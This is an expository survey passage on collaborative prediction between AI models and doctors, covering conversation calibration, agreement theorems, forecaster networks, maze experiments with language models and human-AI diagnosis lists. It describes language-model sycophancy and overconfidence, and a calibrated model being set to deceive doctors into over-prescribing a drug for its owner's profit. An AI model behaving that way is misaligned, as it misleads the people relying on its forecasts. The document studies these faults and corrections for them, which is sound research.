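*Collaborative Prediction* reaches the two higher standards with a stronger form of conversation calibration. Let $x_t$ be the model's data about patient $t$ and $z_t$ what the doctor has observed. Let $H_M$ be a set of rules that turn $x_t$ into a forecast, such as all linear formulas with bounded coefficients, and let $H_D$ be a similar set for $z_t$. Both sets include every constant forecast. The doctor has no *conversation swap regret* if, for every message $k$ in which the doctor speaks, every pair of values $v'$ and $v$, and every rule $h$ in $H_D$,

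$$\sum_{t:\,p_t^{(k-1)}=v',\;p_t^{(k)}=v}(v-y_t)^2\;\le\sum_{t:\,p_t^{(k-1)}=v',\;p_t^{(k)}=v}(h(z_t)-y_t)^2.$$

The condition for the model is the same, with $H_M$ and $x_t$.

If no rule in $H_D$ beats the doctor's forecasts within any of these groups, then none beats them over all patients. Later messages don't raise the error, so the final forecast is at least as accurate as the best rule in $H_D$. By the same argument, it is also at least as accurate as the best rule in $H_M$.

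The condition also requires the model to keep using its own data. If the doctor in the original two-bit example ignores the model, the model must still use $a$ among the patients who received each reply, which lowers the error from 0.24 to 0.20.

A program can meet the condition whenever there is an efficient online algorithm that does almost as well as the best rule in its set. Such algorithms exist for linear rules. The program converts the algorithm into one without swap regret and runs separate copies of it, as it would for conversation calibration. The program needs only its own party's data and the forecasts it receives.

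The doctor's side is harder to check than conversation calibration, because the hospital would also need a record of everything the doctor observed.

### The weak learning condition

Let $H_J$ be a set of joint rules, which use both $x_t$ and $z_t$. The sets $H_M$, $H_D$ and $H_J$ satisfy the *weak learning condition* if, for every distribution of patients and outcomes, whenever a joint rule has expected squared error lower than the best constant forecast's by $\gamma>0$, some rule in $H_M$ or $H_D$ has error lower than that forecast's by at least $w(\gamma)$. The function $w$ is strictly increasing and positive for every $\gamma>0$, but $w(\gamma)$ may be much smaller than $\gamma$.

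The exclusive-or example fails this test because the joint rule improves on a constant 50% forecast by 0.25, while no rule based on one sign improves on it.

To see why the condition is enough, suppose that at some message both parties give the same forecast for every patient. Consider the patients whose shared forecast is $v$.

1. No constant forecast does better than $v$ on these patients, because constants are among the rules in both sets. So $v$ is their actual frequency of sepsis.
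2. No other rule in $H_M$ or $H_D$ does better either, because neither party has conversation swap regret.
3. If a joint rule did better, the weak learning condition, applied to these patients alone, would supply a rule of one party that also did better. Step 2 rules this out.

So no joint rule beats the agreed forecast for any value of $v$, and therefore none beats it overall. The condition must hold for every distribution because nobody knows in advance which patients will end up with the same forecast.

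Two parties will rarely match on every patient at the same message. *Collaborative Prediction* therefore has them exchange $K$ messages about each patient, even if they agree earlier. The argument behind the agreement theorem then shows that, apart from calibration errors, there is some message at which the forecast changes by $\varepsilon$ or more for at most a fraction $1/(2K\varepsilon^2)$ of patients. With 1,000 messages and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 5%. The paper proves that this near-match is enough for the accuracy argument, with a small loss of accuracy. Since later messages don't raise the error, the final forecasts also compete with the best joint rule.

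### Evidence that is useless on its own

In the linear case, a conversation can recover evidence that would be useless on its own. Suppose a bedside test should read 1 for patients who will develop sepsis and 0 for the others, but half of the test kits read one too high. The doctor sees the reading, and the model's input includes which kit was used. The reading minus the kit's error equals the outcome, so a linear rule that uses both predicts the outcome perfectly.

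| Kit reads too high | Reading | Patients | Sepsis cases | Message 1 (model) | Message 2 (doctor) | Message 3 (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Yes | 1 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Yes | 2 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and then to zero. As in the exclusive-or example, the model's evidence alone doesn't help predict who will fall ill, but the doctor's does. Once the doctor replies 50%, the model can infer that the reading was 1 and work out who will fall ill.

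If the parties stopped as soon as they agreed, they would stop at the second message for the 200 patients with a reading of 1, with both forecasts at 50%. No formula that combines the two parties' separate forecasts can have an error below the doctor's 0.125, because the model's own forecast is always 50%.

The table also shows why the rules must be compared within groups of patients with the same forecast. Over all 400 patients, no linear rule of either party is more accurate than the doctor's replies. The model's evidence is useful only among the patients for whom the doctor said 50%.

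Linear rules always satisfy the weak learning condition if they are bounded. Let the joint rule be $f(x)+g(z)+c$, where $f$ and $g$ take values between $-C$ and $C$ for some $C\ge\frac12$. Each party may scale down its own part and add any constant. Let $\mu$ be the average outcome, and write $r$ for the joint rule minus $\mu$. If the joint rule beats $\mu$ by $\gamma$, then

$$\gamma\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E[r\,(y-\mu)]-\mathbb E[r^2]\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E[r\,(y-\mu)].$$

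The constants in $r$ contribute nothing to the last expression, because $y-\mu$ averages to zero. So $\mathbb E[f(x)(y-\mu)]$ and $\mathbb E[g(z)(y-\mu)]$ add up to at least $\gamma/2$, and one of them, say the first, is at least $\gamma/4$. The model can then forecast $\mu+\alpha f(x)$, which beats $\mu$ by at least

$$\frac{\alpha\gamma}2-\alpha^2C^2=\frac{\gamma^2}{16C^2}\qquad\text{for }\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{4C^2}.$$

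In the original two-bit example, the joint rule gains 0.05 and the model alone gains 0.04, far more than the 0.0006 that this formula guarantees for $C=\frac12$. But *Collaborative Prediction* shows that no general guarantee can avoid the square. In the worst cases, each party has a weak signal hidden by heavy noise, and the noise cancels only when they combine their data.

That square makes the theorem's bound on the number of messages very large. For ideal Bayesians and linear rules, the final forecast's squared error after $K$ messages exceeds that of the best joint rule by at most order $K^{-1/6}$. With the constants set to 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes a million messages. That gap is still large, because always forecasting 50% gives a squared error of 0.25.

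The guarantee also depends on which joint rules are in $H_J$. With only linear rules, the theorem applies even to the exclusive-or example, but the best linear rule there always forecasts 50%, so the parties gain nothing. With richer rules the condition may fail, and whenever it does, there are records on which neither party has swap regret but a joint rule still does better. No weaker condition would therefore support this argument.

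### When evidence overlaps

In earlier work on ideal Bayesians, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) showed in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that agreement is as good as pooling all the evidence when the two parties' pieces of evidence are *substitutes*. This means that learning the model's evidence reduces expected squared error by no more for someone who already has the doctor's evidence than for someone who doesn't. They require this to remain true however one narrows down what each party might have observed, because a conversation gradually rules out possibilities on both sides.

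In the exclusive-or example, the first sign is worth nothing alone but 0.25 to someone who knows the second, so the signs are not substitutes. In the original two-bit example, $a$ is worth 0.04 whether or not the other bit is known, which just satisfies the condition for substitutes.

The proof divides the range of forecasts into short intervals. If the parties nearly agree, their forecasts usually fall in the same interval, so the doctor would learn little from being told which interval the model's forecast is in. Within an interval, the rest of the model's evidence hardly changes the model's own forecast, so that evidence is worth little on its own. If the evidence consists of substitutes, it is worth no more to the doctor than it is on its own.

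Frongillo and colleagues say that the parties $\varepsilon$-agree if a quarter of their expected squared difference is at most $\varepsilon$. Each forecast's expected squared distance from the fully informed one is then at most $10\,\varepsilon^{1/3}$. This bound is weak for realistic tolerances. For it to guarantee a typical distance of at most ten percentage points, the parties would have to agree to within about 0.006 percentage points. If the evidence violates the condition by at most $\delta$ on average, the bound rises by $\delta$.

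Kong and Schoenebeck assume instead that the parties' evidence is independent given the outcome. For example, among patients who develop sepsis, the model's data must not help to predict what the doctor sees. Suppose half of all patients develop sepsis and each party's evidence alone points to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Together, their evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, and the doctor can work this out as soon as the model reports its forecast. Under this assumption, the combined evidence never provides more bits of information about the outcome than the sum of what each party's evidence provides alone. So once each of $n$ parties' unshared evidence provides at most $\varepsilon$ bits, all the unshared evidence together provides at most $n\varepsilon$ bits.

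When the two parties' signals are substitutes, the joint gain is at most the sum of their separate gains, so at least one party achieves half of it alone. Substitutes therefore always satisfy the weak learning condition. The condition can also hold without substitutes, as it does for linear rules in the test-kit example, where knowing the kit is worth nothing alone but 0.125 to the doctor. The Bayesian theorems guarantee that the parties pool all their information, but only under certain priors. *Collaborative Prediction* needs no prior and gives a weaker guarantee, that the forecast matches the best rule in $H_J$.

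If the parties can exchange messages other than forecasts, the exclusive-or example is easy, because the model can send its sign in one bit. Bedaywi and colleagues generalise this. If some protocol achieves a given payoff with $c$ bits, their algorithm finds one that comes within $\varepsilon$ of that payoff using about $2^{O(c)}/\varepsilon^2$ bits, however much evidence the parties hold. They prove that such short protocols exist whenever the weak learning condition holds, and in other cases too. But the algorithm needs the joint distribution of everything the parties might observe, and its running time grows with the number of possible observations, which is enormous for a real patient record.

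### Chains and networks of forecasters

In a hospital, one department may pass a forecast to the next without discussion. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies networks in which each party learns only once. Each party sees the forecasts of the parties before it and some of the features, fits a linear regression to them, and passes on only its own forecast.

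Evidence can be lost when each party passes on only its forecast. Suppose the outcome $y$ and the feature $x_1$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and $x_2=y-x_1$. The first party sees only $x_1$, which doesn't help it predict $y$, so it always forecasts 0. The second party sees $x_2$ and can do no better than forecast $x_2/2$, which has an expected squared error of 1/2, although $x_1+x_2$ equals $y$. If a third party sees $x_1$, it can double the forecast it receives, add $x_1$ and recover $y$.

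Repeating the features along the path helps in general. Suppose that on a path of $D$ parties, any $M$ in a row together see all the features. Kearns and colleagues prove that the last party's error exceeds that of the best linear rule on all features by at most order $M/\sqrt D$. Each party could copy the forecast it receives, so the error never rises along the path. At each step it falls by the average squared change in the forecast, as in a conversation. A long path must therefore contain $M$ parties in a row whose forecasts barely differ. None of them can improve its forecast with its own features, so the forecast they nearly share can't be improved much with any feature.

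They also prove that adding parties to a network can't make up for a lack of depth, which is the number of parties on the longest path. For every $D$, there is a distribution with a perfect linear rule on which every network of depth at most $D$, with one feature per party, has an error of at least $1/(D+1)$. A central party can therefore still have a large error even if it hears from thousands of others at once.

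*Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (2026) extends the $M/\sqrt D$ bound to yes-or-no outcomes, using logistic regression instead of linear regression. In *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) ask what a designer can achieve by choosing the network. If each party receives only one forecast and there are at least three features, no finite depth guarantees exact pooling for every distribution. If each party receives two forecasts, a single network, fixed in advance, pools $d$ features exactly for every distribution. This network has depth of order $d\log d$ and order $d^2$ parties, though the constant is very large.

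A conversation between a doctor and a model is also a path, on which the same two parties alternate, so $M=2$. Bateni and colleagues report that the best possible guarantee for long paths is of order $M^2/D$. With the constants set to 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 40 messages, compared with a million under the $K^{-1/6}$ bound. The $M^2/D$ guarantee holds for a stable population in which both parties refit a linear regression at every message, not for outcomes an adversary chooses.

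## Tests with language models and people

A hospital can make its own model conversation-calibrated, but the agreement theorems also require its partner's replies to be calibrated given the model's forecasts. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues tested how well language models fill this partner role. They gave two models different halves of the evidence about a task and compared the results when the models exchanged probabilities with the results when they exchanged only recommended actions.

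### What a recommendation leaves out

They begin with an artificial task called chained parities. There are $K$ hidden bits $b_1,\dots,b_K$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first party sees $b_1,b_3,\dots$ and the second sees $b_2,b_4,\dots$. Let $S_j=b_1b_2\cdots b_j$. The event happens with probability

$$\frac12+\sum_{j=1}^K\alpha_jS_j,$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to less than $1/2$. As in the exclusive-or example, $b_2$ alone doesn't help to predict the outcome. It becomes useful to someone who knows $b_1$, and $b_3$ becomes useful to someone who knows $b_1b_2$.

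If the parties exchange probabilities, message $k$ is $\frac12+\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_jS_j$. The speaker works out $S_{k-1}$ from the previous forecast, multiplies it by $b_k$ to get $S_k$, and adds $\alpha_kS_k$ to that forecast. All later terms average to zero because each contains a bit that the speaker doesn't know. Message $k$ lowers the expected squared error by $\alpha_k^2$, and after $K$ messages the parties have pooled all their evidence. The method works only if every possible history produces a different forecast.

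If the two parties tell each other only whether yes or no is more likely, no message after the first conveys new information. The first party says yes when $b_1=+1$. The second party's forecast is then $\frac12+b_1(\alpha_1+\alpha_2b_2)$, which is on the same side of 50% as the first party's whenever $\alpha_1>\alpha_2$. The second party therefore repeats the first answer whatever $b_2$ is, so the first party learns nothing, and every later message is the same. The table shows the case $b_1=+1$ with weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

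| $b_2$ | $b_3$ | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 (true probability) | Best answer | Answer if they exchange only yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 70% | 85% | 95% | yes | yes |
| +1 | −1 | 70% | 85% | 75% | yes | yes |
| −1 | +1 | 70% | 55% | 45% | no | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 70% | 55% | 65% | yes | yes |

The case $b_1=-1$ is symmetric, so the yes-or-no conversation ends with the wrong answer a quarter of the time. These errors occur only when the decision is close, so the parties' answer still matches the outcome in 70% of cases, compared with 72.5% for parties who exchange probabilities.

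The probabilities also have to be precise. A forecast in whole percentages can take only 101 values, fewer than the 128 possible histories of just seven bits.

Shi and colleagues tested the theory with small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models. They trained a new network for each message, so any improvement had to come through the messages. Over five messages, the error of the networks that exchanged probabilities followed the predicted curve, while the networks that exchanged answers stopped improving. The task had 30 bits, but the fourth weight was only 0.02 and the rest were smaller, so the experiment mainly tested the first three messages.

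### Overconfidence and sycophancy

Language models often state probabilities that are too extreme. They also tend to move their answers towards whatever the other party has just said, which researchers call sycophancy. Shi and colleagues describe both faults with one formula. If $p^{(k)}$ is the forecast that the speaker's evidence supports, the speaker announces

$$\hat p^{(k)}=\frac12+c\Big(p^{(k)}-\frac12\Big)+\lambda\Big(p^{(k-1)}-\frac12\Big).$$

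An unbiased speaker has $c=1$ and $\lambda=0$. The speaker is overconfident if $c$ is above 1 and underconfident if it is below 1. A positive $\lambda$ shifts the forecast towards the side that the other party favoured.

Sycophancy can escape an ordinary calibration test. Suppose a doctor forecasting sepsis always announces the average of their own forecast and the model's ($c=\lambda=\frac12$). For 100 patients, the model predicts 60% and the doctor's evidence supports 20%. For another 100, the model predicts 20% and the doctor's evidence supports 60%. The doctor announces 40% for all 200 patients, and 80 of them develop sepsis, so the announced forecast is perfectly calibrated. But 20 of the first 100 patients develop sepsis, compared with 60 of the second 100. The doctor is therefore off by 20 percentage points in each group when patients are sorted by the model's forecast, and so is not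 conversation calibrated.

A program can correct this bias using records of past conversations, without knowing $c$ or $\lambda$. In this example, it would replace the doctor's 40% with 20% if the model had forecast 60%, and with 60% if the model had forecast 20%. For the chained-parity task, Shi and colleagues prove that with enough data the correction recovers $p^{(k)}$ exactly for any $c>0$. If $c=0$, the speaker only echoes the other party, so the message contains none of the speaker's own evidence and no correction can recover it.

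An uncorrected bias can make the listener draw the wrong conclusion. In the table above, suppose the second party has evidence that supports 85%, but halves every forecast's distance from 50% and so announces 67.5%. The first party knows that an unbiased partner could only say 55% or 85%. Since 67.5% is closer to 55%, the first party concludes that $b_2$ is $-1$ when it is $+1$.

### Two models in a maze

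The main experiment uses mazes on a six-by-six grid, with a single correct path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each party's map hides half the squares, and the two maps together show the whole maze. Before every step, the parties exchange four messages, each containing either one recommended move or a probability for each of the four directions. They then make the move that the last speaker considers most likely, and one wrong move ends the attempt.

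Small transformers trained on this task solved more mazes when they exchanged probabilities. Their success rate rose with each message, but it did not when they exchanged recommended moves instead. In one position, the first network assigned 39% to the correct move, down, and 49% to a wrong one. The second network then assigned 89% to down, and the next two messages raised this to 99%.

Shi and colleagues then used their formula to distort the probabilities, and success fell from one message to the next. When the networks were only overconfident, a correction based on the current forecast alone recovered much of the loss. When they were also sycophantic, a correction based on both the current and previous forecasts recovered nearly all of the loss.

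The same test with general-purpose language models gave weaker results. Shi and colleagues used four OpenAI models, none of which is among the strongest now available: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano, and the older GPT-4.1-mini. Each model attempted each of 30 mazes 10 times. For three of the models, exchanging stated probabilities worked about as well as exchanging moves, or worse, while for GPT-4.1-mini it worked slightly better.

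Shi and colleagues next fitted a corrector for each message, using 100 other mazes. Each corrector is a small neural network that takes a model's stated probabilities and the previous corrected forecast, and passes a corrected forecast to the other model. After four messages, correction had at least doubled the average success of every model.

Doubling the chance of completing the path takes only a modest improvement at each step, because the path has at least ten steps. If the chance of a correct move is the same at every step, raising it from 80% to 86% increases the chance of getting ten moves right in a row from 11% to 22%.

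Much of this improvement may come from the layout of the mazes. The path runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude corrector that uses only this fact. If a model favours up or left, the corrector substitutes 50% for down and 50% for right, and otherwise it changes nothing. This worked about as well as the fitted corrector for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5, the fitted corrector did slightly better after several messages, which is the best evidence here that language models can use the finer detail in a partner's calibrated probabilities.

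The measured conversation calibration error also fell for all four models, but this measure partly reflects accuracy. It sorts pairs of successive forecasts into hundreds of thousands of possible cells, but each run has only about 300 forecasts. A forecast that is alone in its cell adds its full distance from the outcome to the error. More accurate forecasts therefore reduce the measured error even if they are no better calibrated.

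Even with correction, the language models solved far fewer mazes than the transformers trained for the task. A corrector receives only probabilities, so it cannot add information that a model missed on its map. The model receiving a partner's probabilities may also be poor at combining them with its own evidence. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when given the whole map, so a general difficulty with mazes doesn't explain the gap.

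Another way to get probabilities is to ask a model the same question ten times and send the share of its answers that chose each move. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as correction did, but cost much more. GPT-5.4-nano's shares were often badly overconfident, and it did no better with them than with stated probabilities.

When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano sent each other full written responses, their success was close to zero. In principle, a single message describing the sender's half of the map would have let the receiver solve the maze alone. The prompt also told the models to hurry, so the failure may be due more to these models and instructions than to any limit of written conversation.

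### How well people forecast

Forecasting contests provide records of people and models answering the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare professional forecasters with automated ones, called bots. In the first tournament of 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer tournament a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance variation. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The top four individual forecasters were still people.

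De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both bots and people.

These scores measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of a forecaster's error is miscalibration. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises more direct evidence about calibration, from an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The platforms' collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

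A calibrated crowd may still fail the condition for agreement, which concerns the forecasts people make after seeing another party's. To test that condition, a contest would have to show people a bot's forecast before they gave their own, then group the results by both forecasts. A tournament of 297 questions is too small for this, because even with forecasts in multiples of 10%, it would average fewer than three questions for each of the 121 possible pairs.

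Other evidence suggests that people often use a model's advice poorly. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI systems did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI system was the better one, a person whose replies were calibrated given its forecasts would not have lowered the team's accuracy.

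### Asking less of the person

Noorani and colleagues propose a method for people who don't state probabilities and may not be calibrated. The doctor lists the diagnoses that seem possible, and a program produces a joint list by removing some and adding others. Let $H$ be the doctor's list, $C$ the joint list and $y$ the correct diagnosis. The program must satisfy

$$\Pr(y\notin C\mid y\in H)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr(y\in C\mid y\notin H)\ge1-\delta.$$

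The first condition limits how often the program removes a correct diagnosis that the doctor had listed, which Noorani and colleagues call counterfactual harm. The second, complementarity, requires the program to recover a large enough share of the diagnoses that the doctor missed.

A rule with two cut-offs produces the shortest lists that meet both conditions, if the true probabilities are known. The program keeps a diagnosis from the doctor's list if its probability exceeds one cut-off, and adds a new diagnosis if its probability exceeds the other. Suppose the cut-offs are 2% for keeping and 30% for adding, and the doctor lists infection and appendicitis. If the model gives 55% to infection, 1% to appendicitis and 35% to kidney stones, the joint list is infection and kidney stones.

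In practice the program uses the model's estimated probabilities and adjusts the cut-offs as outcomes arrive. Write $1-b$ for the cut-off for keeping a diagnosis. After each case in which the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis, the program changes $b$ to

$$b+\eta(e-\varepsilon),$$

where $e$ is 1 if the joint list omitted that diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a small step size. A mistake therefore makes the program more cautious about removing diagnoses. Over $N$ such cases, $b$ changes by $\eta$ times the number of mistakes minus $\varepsilon N$. But $b$ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Above 1 the program removes nothing and makes no mistakes, so $b$ falls again, and below 0 it removes everything, so $b$ rises. The share of mistakes must therefore be within about $1/(\eta N)$ of $\varepsilon$. For $\eta=0.05$ and 1,000 cases, this is two percentage points.

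The guarantee holds on any sequence of cases, even if the doctor changes habits in response to the program. But as with calibration, a program can easily satisfy it without any knowledge, for example by listing every possible diagnosis for 95% of patients and none for the rest. The lists are short and useful only if the model's probabilities are informative.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on several data sets. Each entry gives the share of lists that contained the right answer and the average list length.

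| Task | Human list | Model alone | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising very noisy images | 80%, 2.00 | 91%, 1.65 | 90%, 1.49 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 90%, 9.12 | 93%, 3.14 |

The joint lists contained the correct answer more often than the human lists did. They were also shorter, except with the weaker GPT-4o. But the "human" diagnoses came from a rule-based program that had helped generate synthetic patient records, and no doctor took part. The image lists combined labels that several people had already given.

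Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend the method to conversations. The person and the program exchange lists and free text for as long as the person wants. Users decide what counts as harm. One might object whenever the program omits a correct answer that is on the person's current list, and another only if the person has listed it twice in a row. The program adjusts its cut-offs after each conversation, and over $T$ conversations the share with a harm violation is at most

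$$\varepsilon+\frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

The same bound, with $\delta$ in place of $\varepsilon$, holds for failures of complementarity. Neither bound assumes anything about how the person behaves.

Fifty people tested this version, completing 20 trials each. A participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three whole numbers. An AI assistant that had analysed a noisy copy of the picture replied with its own set of numbers. The participant looked again for half a second and revised the range, the assistant replied once more, and the participant gave a final answer.

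Each participant worked with one of three versions of the assistant, chosen at random. In the strictest version, participants whose initial range included the correct number dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the assistant had also included it and in 35.3% when the assistant had omitted it. In another version, participants who had initially missed the correct number added it in 35.8% of trials when the assistant had listed it and in 6.4% when it had not. The advice therefore influenced participants, but they kept to their own judgement in about two thirds of the trials where they and the assistant differed on whether to include the correct number.

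These comparisons don't measure the effect of the advice alone, because the assistant probably made more mistakes on pictures that were also hard for people. The 35.3% is also uncertain because, with about 330 trials and a harm target of 5%, it rests on roughly 17 trials. The random assignment gives better evidence. Participants abandoned correct answers more often when their version allowed more harm, and recovered more missed answers when it had a stricter complementarity target. The experiment cannot show whether people are conversation calibrated, because participants gave ranges rather than probabilities.

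### A party with other aims

A perfectly calibrated model can still be used to deceive a doctor. Suppose a drug is the best treatment for 30 of 100 patients, and the model can identify them. The doctor has no other evidence and prescribes the drug whenever the probability that it is best is at least 50%. If the model's owner profits from the drug, the model can be made to output 50% for those 30 patients and for 30 others, and 0% for the remaining 40. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the doctor prescribes the drug to 60 patients, twice as many as need it. Calibration limits the deception, since no more than 60 patients can receive a calibrated forecast of 50%, but the forecasts can still leave out information the model has about which patients need the drug.

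Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that consulting several such models can help even if none of them shares the doctor's aims. Let $u(a,y)$ be the doctor's payoff from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be the payoff of the company behind model $i$. The main condition is that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs is close to the doctor's. There must be weights $w_i\ge0$ that add up to 1 and a constant $c$ such that, for every action and outcome,

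$$\Big|\sum_iw_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Each drug company may want patients to recover but also gain from selling its own drug. In a simple average over all the companies, every drug receives the same bonus, so none is favoured. But competition doesn't remove a bias that all the models share. If every company gains whenever patients take any drug, every weighted average is biased against waiting.

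In the basic version, each company first commits to how its model will answer. The doctor knows these commitments, talks to all the models and makes the best use of what they reveal. Suppose a single model with the doctor's aims could lead the doctor to the best action. Then in any Nash equilibrium between the companies, the doctor's expected payoff is at most $2\varepsilon$ lower than with that model.

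To prove this, imagine that one company switches to the ideal model's answers. The doctor then learns the best action, whichever company has switched. In equilibrium no company gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise either. Writing "ideal" for the situation after the switch and "eq" for the equilibrium,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{ideal}}[u]-c-\varepsilon\;\le\;\sum_iw_i\,\mathbb E_{\text{ideal}}[U_i]\;\le\;\sum_iw_i\,\mathbb E_{\text{eq}}[U_i]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\text{eq}}[u]-c+\varepsilon.$$

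The constant $c$ cancels, which leaves the bound. The doctor never needs to know the weights. The same bound holds if the doctor tries all the models and then uses only the best one, even if no model could fully convey the best action.

Another version requires less strategic skill from the doctor, who reports honest expectations and usually picks the best action. It relies on the bound that Frongillo and colleagues proved for evidence consisting of substitutes. With three treatments and a 5% chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement, this version needs about $10^{16}$ messages to keep just one of the error terms to 0.1.

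Collina and colleagues also tested whether weighted averages of this kind exist. They wrote 100 variations of a prompt that asks a language model to rate films, and compared the resulting ratings with average human ratings. The best non-negative combination of the 100 had a mean squared error about 75% lower than that of the best single variation. For moral judgements about 1,000 scenarios the reduction was about 52%, but a language model with the original prompt stood in for the human. In opinion polls, combinations of up to nine language models matched individual people's answers better than any single model did.

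For films, the simple average was worse than the best single version, so the weights matter. These experiments measure average error, whereas the theorem requires a small error for every action and outcome, which is much more demanding.

In further simulations with up to six competing models, the user's equilibrium payoff never fell below the theoretical bound and usually rose with the number of models. Collina and colleagues computed the equilibria directly for small games with three to five possible states of the world. Real companies may not be in equilibrium, and real users cannot know how every model will respond.

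### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Calibration algorithms learn from outcomes, and so do the maze correctors and the programs that adjust lists. If a hospital sees 1,000 patients a day and learns each outcome a week later, it has to make 7,000 forecasts before it receives the first result. It could run 7,000 copies of the interval algorithm in rotation, so that each copy learns its last outcome before it makes its next forecast. With $D$ copies, each handles $T/D$ patients, and the bound on the total calibration error becomes

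$$D\cdot\frac32\Big(\frac TD\Big)^{2/3}=\frac32\,D^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

For a million patients, delayed results raise the bound on the average error from 0.015 to 0.29. These figures allow for an adversary who exploits the delay. In a stable population, waiting a week for results would do little harm.

Some outcomes can't be observed because people act on the forecast. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis if they go untreated. Doctors treat the 60 who look most ill, and 4 of the other 40 develop sepsis. The observed rate among untreated patients is 10%, but the 40% forecast is still exactly right if 36 of the treated patients would have developed sepsis without treatment. A calibration program trained only on untreated patients would lower the forecast to 10%, and a doctor who trusted it might then withhold antibiotics from a patient who needed them.

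Forecasters outside medicine have the same problem with conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one result occurs, so nobody can observe what would have followed the other. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

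Contest results may not carry over to distant events either. All 297 questions in the Metaculus tournament of early 2026 were resolved by May of that year. A forecaster with a good record on such questions may also do well on one that takes decades to settle, but no calibration guarantee ensures this.
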